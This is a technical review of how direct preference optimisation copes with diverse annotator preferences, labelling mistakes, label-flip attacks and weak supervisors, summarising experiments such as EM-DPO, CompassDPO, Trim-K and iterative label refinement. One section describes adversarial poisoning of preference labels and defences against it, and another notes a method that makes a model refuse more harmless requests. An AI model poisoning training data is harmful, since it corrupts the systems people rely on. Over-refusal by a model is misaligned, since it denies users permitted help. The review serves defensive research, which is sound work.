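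DPO ranks answers by how often they would win against the other answers in the dataset, a voting rule known as the Borda count, so the ranking depends on which answers the developer compared. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the ranking, and for 136 it changed the winner.

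Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. If a developer has two labels from each annotator, a model can learn how often one person makes both choices, and so estimate how much people's preferences vary. Write $\Delta_u$ for how much more a user of type $u$ values answer A than answer B, and $\bar\Delta$ for the average over users. Then

$$P(A\succ B)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

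DPO in effect uses only the first term. The second term, in which $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function, approximately corrects for the spread of preferences. In a simulation with three user types and 40 possible answers, this correction moved DPO's policy towards the answers with the highest average reward.

An exact method exists if one person of every type labels each pair. Suppose there are $n$ equally common types. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all of them choose A, compared with all of them choosing B, are

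$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\,n\bar\Delta}$$

These odds depend only on the average, which is what the policy needs to learn. Training on the unanimous pairs, with the margin multiplied by $n$, is therefore consistent, meaning that it finds the best policy given enough data.

But the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. With ten types that each choose the short answer 60% of the time, only 0.6% of pairs would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must discard these pairs too. This is because the chance of a mixed vote depends on how strong each type's preference is, and a single policy represents only the average. Direct training therefore can't be consistent and also use the labels efficiently.

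They tested the unanimous-pairs method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on dialogues relabelled for three simulated types with different preferences for length. The trained model's ranking matched the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But they redrew the three votes on each pair until all of them agreed, so the test doesn't measure the effect of losing pairs without unanimous votes, which is the method's main drawback.

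For practical use, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each annotator type, averaging the scores, relabelling the pairs and then running ordinary DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and pay to train the extra models. Somebody also has to decide whether the average is fair. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one who may care just as much. The researchers call the choice of average a social and policy question.

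### Finding groups nobody has identified

Developers rarely know which preference group each annotator belongs to. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the labels can't reveal these groups if each person makes only one choice between two answers, however many people take part. For example, if half the population likes length and the other half dislikes it equally strongly, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

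Adding a third answer separates these cases. In the example below, people who like long answers value the short, medium and long answers at −2, 0 and 2 points, and the others value them at 2, 0 and −2.

| Population | Choose short | Choose medium | Choose long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed groups | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each person only has to pick a favourite from the three answers. The underlying theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that people's tastes don't affect which answers they see. The "necessity" of three-way choices in the paper's subtitle applies only when each person labels once. Many varied two-way choices from one person can also reveal their tastes, though more features require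 more choices.

Their training method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the model, one for each group of annotators. It uses how well each copy predicts an annotator's choices to estimate how likely that annotator is to belong to each group. It then trains each copy, giving more weight to labels from annotators who are likely to belong to its group, and repeats both steps. A second method combines the groups into one policy that minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses by not having its own model. Because regret compares rewards within one group, adding a constant to that group's rewards doesn't change its regret.

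The experiment simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and let each user make one choice. The table shows how often the best available model for each group predicted its members' preferences.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two answers | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three answers | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
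| Separate models, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but the method achieved only a modest part of the gain that would come from knowing the groups. On simulated users from four countries, each answering 32 questions, EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for two countries and less accurate for the other two. The combined policy lowered the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 on the country data and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data.

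### Telling mistakes from differences in preference

Sometimes one side is wrong. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer the long answer about sleep because it sounds confident, and miss that it recommends a tenfold overdose of a supplement. A soft label of 0.7 preserves their mistake. A method that looks for hidden groups might even treat the mistake as a real preference and train a separate model for these annotators.

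Zhang and colleagues traced the disagreement to errors in an answer in 14% and 24% of divided pairs in their two datasets. *RE-PO* (2025) goes further and treats disagreement in MultiPref as a matter of annotators' reliability. For Llama 3 8B, estimating each annotator's reliability raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%. But an LLM judge produces that score, so the gain doesn't prove that the down-weighted labels were mistakes. Results broken down by unanimous, divided and tied pairs, the grouping that *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses for MultiPref, would show more clearly who benefits.

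Asking the same people again can show whether a split is stable. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that repeated labels, combined with an option not to choose, distinguish three explanations for a split that look the same in anonymous two-way votes. In each row below, the short answer gets 60% of the votes.

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Would decline to choose |
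|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing short 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose short, 40% always long | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose short, 80% don't mind | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The gap between the first two columns of figures measures stable differences between people. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably tell when to average out noise, when to personalise and when to ask for more information, but only with both kinds of extra label. Real annotators, however, may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make wavering look like a firm preference. With the thresholds in those simulations, the paper's guarantee for a single pair also requires about 9,000 people to label that pair twice. The guarantee is conservative, but a developer would still have to combine data from many similar pairs.

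However, someone who is always persuaded by a confident tone will choose the same false answer twice, and the calculation will count this as a stable preference. Saravanan and colleagues therefore don't claim that every lasting disagreement deserves respect.

Asking annotators for reasons can reveal more than their labels alone. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged whether the explanations supported the labels. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation. *EVADE* (2025) builds on this approach, using language models to write and check explanations. Judging two long answers is a different task, and people can stand by a bad reason, but reasons would at least help the developer separate preferences, such as "I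 wanted something short", from factual claims that can be checked, such as "the long one has the right dose".

When an answer makes factual claims, the developer can check them, show annotators any error and ask them to choose again. If most of the 70% switch to the short answer, their first labels were mistakes. The developer can also correct the dose in the long answer and collect new labels. Any remaining split must have another cause, such as how much people want to read at two in the morning.

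## Whether the corrections survive patterned errors and weak supervisors

Most methods for correcting bad labels have passed tests in which researchers flipped some labels at random, but hurried people and biased judges don't make mistakes at random. A few studies have tested these methods on harder kinds of error, where they often do worse.

### Random flips on safety labels

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared six forms of DPO on pairs labelled for which answer was safer. They flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of about 27,000 training labels at random and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on each version. GPT-4.1 mini then compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, and a safety classifier counted unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Before training, the model won 40.2% of the comparisons and gave unsafe answers to 73.3% of the prompts.

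| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Unsafe answers, no flips and 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1%, 69.1% |
| Label smoothing | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3%, 71.3% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8%, 65.7% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7%, 68.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0%, 32.0% |
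| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0%, 22.1% |

At 30% flips, robust DPO led plain DPO by only about one point, even though the errors were exactly the kind it assumes. Liu and colleagues ran the older methods with the settings their inventors recommended, so robust DPO probably didn't have the true flip rate, which it needs.

Dr.DPO and CompassDPO did far better. Both limit the influence of high-loss pairs, whose labels most contradict the model. CompassDPO caps losses in the top 30% of each training batch. After the first 30% of training, it also mixes in the reversed label for a few pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model. When Liu and colleagues tested each part alone, capping produced the larger improvement.

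But most of this advantage has little to do with the flips. CompassDPO led DPO by 15.7 points with no labels flipped and by 13.3 points with 30% flipped. Even with 30% flipped, it beat DPO trained on the original labels. Either the original labels contain a great many errors, or CompassDPO trains the model better for some other reason. A model can also score well on safety by refusing too much. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO refused more harmless requests than DPO, though fewer than Dr.DPO.

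CompassDPO also depends on the model having learned roughly the right preference before the method starts treating labels as suspect. Without this waiting period, it could do worse than plain DPO. Random flips leave most labels right, so a short wait is enough. But if a judge mislabels most pairs of some kind, a longer wait only trains the model further on those errors.

### Flips chosen to do damage

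The opposite extreme from random error is an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) set out to provide a guarantee that holds for every possible set of flips. Such a guarantee would also cover an AI judge's biases, provided the number of wrong labels stays under a known limit.

The theory covers log-linear policies, a simplified kind in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features. Let $v$ be the feature difference between the answer labelled as better and the other, and $m$ the margin. Training on this label moves the weights along $v$ with strength $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and training on the flipped label moves them the opposite way with strength $\beta\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by $\beta v$ at every stage of training.

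The developer can therefore calculate how much damage a flip on each pair could do, without knowing which labels are wrong. The defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs where a flip could do the most damage, with $K$ set to the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps those pairs but reduces their weight.

Write $s_j$ for the $j$-th largest potential damage among $N$ pairs. Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever $K$ labels the attacker flips, the gradient after trimming differs from plain DPO's gradient on clean labels by at most

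$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j+\frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N}+\frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first two terms bound the effect of discarding data, and the last bounds the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. But by the same reasoning, plain DPO differs by at most the first term, so this formula can't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which a developer can't compute without the clean labels, and acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't rank methods.

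The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments with 160,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The researchers described each answer by 384 fixed features and trained 384 weights, which is far simpler than tuning a language model. They measured how far each policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the most damaging pairs, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The test favoured trimming, because the defender knew the number of flips and ranked the pairs as the attacker did, so trimming removed exactly the flipped pairs.

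A targeted attack, which chose flips to steer the policy towards a particular goal, was harder to stop. Trimming combined with a penalty for moving away from the reference model gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. In tests with fewer flips, losing data could do more harm than the attack would have done.

If an AI judge favours long answers, trimming might remove many of its worst labels, because a large gap in length can produce a large difference in features. It would also remove people's correct labels on those pairs, since the rule doesn't depend on who supplied them. The developer also has to guess how many labels are wrong. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, and trimming discards good data if it is too high.

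### Errors that follow a pattern

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random and patterned label flips on the same model and data, Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's human comparisons. The patterned flips were based on length and taught the model that shorter is better. Once they reached 20%, Dr.DPO performed worse than plain DPO, although it beat plain DPO by 11 points in Liu and colleagues' test with 30% random flips.

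The likely explanation is the same problem that makes filtering by loss risky. Once the model has learned to prefer short answers, Dr.DPO gives less weight to many of the correct labels because they contradict that preference. CompassDPO might fail in the same way, but Liu and colleagues tested it only with randomly flipped labels. The performance of GAPO, which *Learning Where It Matters* proposes, declined gradually under both kinds of error, though its inventors ran the test.

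Whether patterned errors mislead the model also depends on the data. In simulations, Luo and colleagues let the chance of a flipped label depend on the answers' features. When the features followed a symmetric bell curve, these errors, like random flips, did not change which features the model learned to favour. When the features were skewed, the errors could change which ones it favoured, and the researchers' own method, which weights labels by reliability, had the lowest error. At a flip rate of 40%, no method correctly recovered which features to favour.

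They also tested how obvious a wrong label has to be before a method can reverse it. When only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, their method reversed between 27% and 85% of the flips, depending on how clear the pairs were, and 98–99% of its reversals were correct. No method could undo flips when the two answers were close in quality. Those errors may matter less, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm.

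The damage from a patterned error depends on how often it changes which answer wins, and some consistent errors do almost none. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 ratings. A consistent shift in the ratings barely changed the models' benchmark scores, presumably because it left most of the rankings intact. Random ratings did more harm as their share grew. With 25% of the ratings randomised, the model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, still close to its score on clean ratings. With all of them randomised, it scored 53.2%, close to chance.

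The standard corrections seem to fail when the errors come from a real judge. Pham and colleagues found that label smoothing, IPO and a distributionally robust loss all did worse than plain DPO in one setting of their image experiments, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplied the labels. Their own method beat the best of the three by 0.27 on PickScore, a larger gap than most of those in their main comparison. However, only their method used human labels to estimate the judge's errors, which gave it an important advantage.

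### Weak supervisors and stronger models

A researcher can let a weak supervisor make its own mistakes instead of flipping correct labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses small models to supervise larger ones on tasks with measurable results. The aim is to study what happens when models take on work that people can't check reliably.

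| Task | Supervisor | Model in training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion | Correct final answer |
| School maths problems | 7 billion | 70 billion | Correct final answer |
| Database queries in SQL | 2 billion | 70 billion | Correct result when run |
| Following instructions safely | 2 billion | 7 billion | GPT-4o's preference over a reference answer |

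One copy of the supervisor learned from correct answers to half the prompts, then wrote example answers for the other half. Another copy learned to pick correct answers over poor ones, then labelled preference pairs. The larger model first imitated the example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then went through several rounds of DPO, writing new answers in each round for the supervisor to compare.

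The larger models became more accurate than the supervisors whose answers they had imitated, but they fell well short of models trained on correct examples. DPO added little or nothing in all four settings and sometimes made the model worse, although it should have closed some of this gap.

The researchers had helped DPO by training on only the 15% of comparisons about which the supervisor was most confident. In the smaller maths setting, this gave 36% accuracy after one round, compared with 32% when they used every comparison.

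In that setting, Ye and colleagues also replaced the supervisor's comparisons with perfect ones based on the known answers. DPO then improved the model, even when it had started from flawed examples. The supervisor's comparisons were therefore at least partly responsible for DPO's earlier failure.

They then tried the corrected losses with the weak supervisor's labels, again in the smaller maths setting. The last row of the table shows iterative label refinement, their own alternative to DPO.

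| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Every form of DPO scored lower at the end than after the first round. Label smoothing lost the least, while robust DPO, which amplifies labels on the assumption that errors are random, came last in every round. The test had about 3,000 problems, which gives each figure a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the order among the four is uncertain. Iterative label refinement's lead of nearly four points over DPO is much harder to attribute to chance.

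Ye and colleagues argue that the corrections failed because the supervisor's errors were systematic. That is plausible, since a small model that handles percentages incorrectly will misjudge many problems about percentages. But they didn't run the same test with an equal number of random errors. The experiment shows that the corrections failed with a real weak supervisor, but not how much of the failure came from the pattern of errors.

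### Why no value of beta works

Ye and colleagues repeated the smaller maths experiment with values of beta from 0.01 to 10, using perfect comparisons, the supervisor's comparisons, or an equal mixture of the two.

With perfect comparisons, a lower beta gave better results because it let the model move further from its flawed starting point. As the comparisons got worse, a low beta did more harm. With the supervisor's comparisons alone, DPO improved the model only when beta was within a narrow, fairly high range. Below that range, the model over-optimised, learning the supervisor's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

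A high beta has its own drawback, because it can leave the model's existing mistakes in place. Suppose the model has learned a wrong method from the example answers and favours it over the right one by 20 to 1. If three quarters of the labels favour the right method, the best margin is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. At a beta of 0.1, this raises the odds of the right method about 59,000-fold, which easily corrects the mistake. At a beta of 3, it raises them by only 44%, and the model still favours the wrong method by about 14 to 1.

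On another kind of problem, three quarters of the labels might favour the wrong method. A beta of 0.1 would then shift the odds 59,000-fold in the wrong direction, while a beta of 3 would shift them much less. The developer has to choose one beta for both kinds of problem, usually without knowing which problems are of which kind.

The half-and-half mixture is the closest of these tests to pooled labels. If the supervisor picks the wrong answer on 80% of a certain type of pair, adding an equal number of perfect labels raises the right answer's share to 60%. That share can't fall below half however bad the supervisor is, so the best margin never favours the wrong answer. But Ye and colleagues found that low values of beta did worse as the comparisons deteriorated. This suggests that reversed preferences aren't the only problem and that the model may also be memorising individual wrong labels.

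### Repairing the examples instead

Iterative label refinement uses comparisons to improve the example answers. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, where it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the old one.
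4. Replace the old answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.
5. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the revised examples.

Suppose that only one of the two answers to each of 20 prompts is correct. The new answer is correct for ten prompts and the old answer for the other ten. With a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, the dataset would gain six correct answers and lose four, for a net gain of two. Each wrong comparison spoils only one example, and imitation has no close equivalent to DPO's growing weight on wrong labels.

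Retraining from a fresh copy also removes the need to choose beta. After one round, the refined model had already moved further from the first fine-tuned model than the DPO model had. Refinement beat DPO in all four settings, and on maths its advantage was larger for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The supervisor's judgement mattered even though it was poor. When the researchers replaced 15% of the examples in each round without asking the supervisor, the models got worse on every task. Retraining seems to matter as well. In one variant, the supervisor compared new answers with the original examples, as in refinement, but the researchers used those comparisons for DPO. Accuracy after four rounds was 34.8%, less than a percentage point above ordinary DPO.

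The method trains three models in every round, so it takes more training runs than DPO. The new answers come from models that learned from the same flawed examples, so both the old and new answers may be wrong, in which case comparing them can't help. The developer also still has to decide whether to trust people or an AI judge. A judge that prefers long answers would gradually replace the short examples with long ones, and the model would learn to imitate them.

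### The study with hurried workers

Ye and colleagues also ran a study with people, in which online workers answered 1,000 everyday instructions. The workers had one to two minutes for each answer and could not look anything up. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, wrote that it was a forest in nature that doesn't appear on maps. Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on these answers. Workers then made 1,000 comparisons per round for each method, spending 30 seconds to a minute per comparison. In the refinement condition, a worker replaced the forest answer with the model's explanation, which correctly described a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

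In GPT-4o's evaluations, refinement improved the model more than DPO did over two rounds. DPO clearly helped too, with quick gains that levelled off at a low beta and slow gains at a high beta. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that these results most resemble their simulations with flawed examples and reliable comparisons. Apparently people could still compare two answers to ordinary instructions quite well in under a minute, so the study provides little evidence about comparisons that people get badly wrong.

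DPO was at some disadvantage in the study. The researchers collected its comparisons on answers from a model trained with a beta of 0.1, then reused them for the other values. In the second round, the models with other betas therefore trained on answers they hadn't generated.

One of the screening questions is also relevant to disagreements about length. A user asks how to compute the area of a circle with radius 5. One answer gives only the result, $25\pi$, and the other adds the formula and the working. Both are correct, but workers had to choose the longer answer to qualify. That requirement is reasonable because the user asked how to compute the area, but it could screen out some people who prefer short answers.

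### Weak supervision can also work

No direct replication of Ye and colleagues' study seems to have appeared by October 2026, but two related results limit what it implies.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B with DPO on pairs in which weak models wrote both answers. Using Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for the chosen answers gave an average score 0.4 points higher than training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen answers were much better. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers instead, the trained model gained 5.5 points on the maths benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, although Llama was worse at it than the model being trained.

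This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues' findings. The chosen answers only had to be better than the rejected ones, so the labels could be mostly right even though both answers were mediocre. Their tests with perfect comparisons are consistent with this, since DPO could improve a model that had learned from poor examples as long as the comparisons were reliable.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, is a more direct challenge. According to its project page, *CW PO* (2026), the researchers trained a small model on some human-labelled pairs, had it label the rest, and weighted each pair by the model's confidence. With 20% of the human labels, this beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them.

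Filtering by confidence also helped in Ye and colleagues' experiments, raising DPO's accuracy from 32% to 36%, but not enough to make DPO useful. The tasks may explain the difference. A small model can learn from a few thousand human labels what sort of answer people like, and be confident mostly where their preference is obvious. On maths, it can be confident about a wrong answer because it has misunderstood the problem, and a confidence filter doesn't remove mistakes like that.

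### The missing comparison

These studies are hard to combine because they differ in where the wrong labels came from and in how they measured success.

| Study | Source of wrong labels | How it measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Random flips | GPT-4.1 mini and safety classifiers |
| Yang and colleagues | Random and chosen flips | Distance from the policy trained on clean labels |
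| *Learning Where It Matters* | Random and length-based flips | Accuracy at ranking answers |
| Pham and colleagues | A real AI judge | PickScore, trained on people's choices |
| Ye and colleagues, maths | A small trained model | Known answers |
| Ye and colleagues, workers | Hurried people | GPT-4o |

None of these studies combines human labels, AI labels and an independent standard that can show either source to be wrong. A conclusive test would need all three. People and an AI judge would label the same pairs of responses, and the researchers would score the trained models against the independent standard. For maths and code, that standard could be known answers. For factual advice it could be expert judgement, and for matters of taste, the judgement of the person who made the request.

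The methods should also have equal budgets. At $1 for a human label and one cent for an AI label, $10,000 buys 10,000 human labels, a million AI labels, or 5,000 human and 500,000 AI labels. The researchers could spend each budget as the method's supporters recommend, including computing costs such as the extra training runs for iterative label refinement. They should choose beta separately for each method, using only the labels bought with its budget. Otherwise, information from the independent standard would leak into training.

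Two simple controls would make the results much easier to interpret. A run on human labels alone would show whether the AI labels add anything. A run with the same number of errors placed at random would show how much of the damage comes from the errors' pattern, which Ye and colleagues' experiment couldn't determine.

The researchers would need roughly 4,400 test questions per model, or fewer if both models answered the same ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference between two models that are each right about half the time. They would need that many for each kind of task, because a method that helps with maths but harms advice about sleep could look harmless on average.
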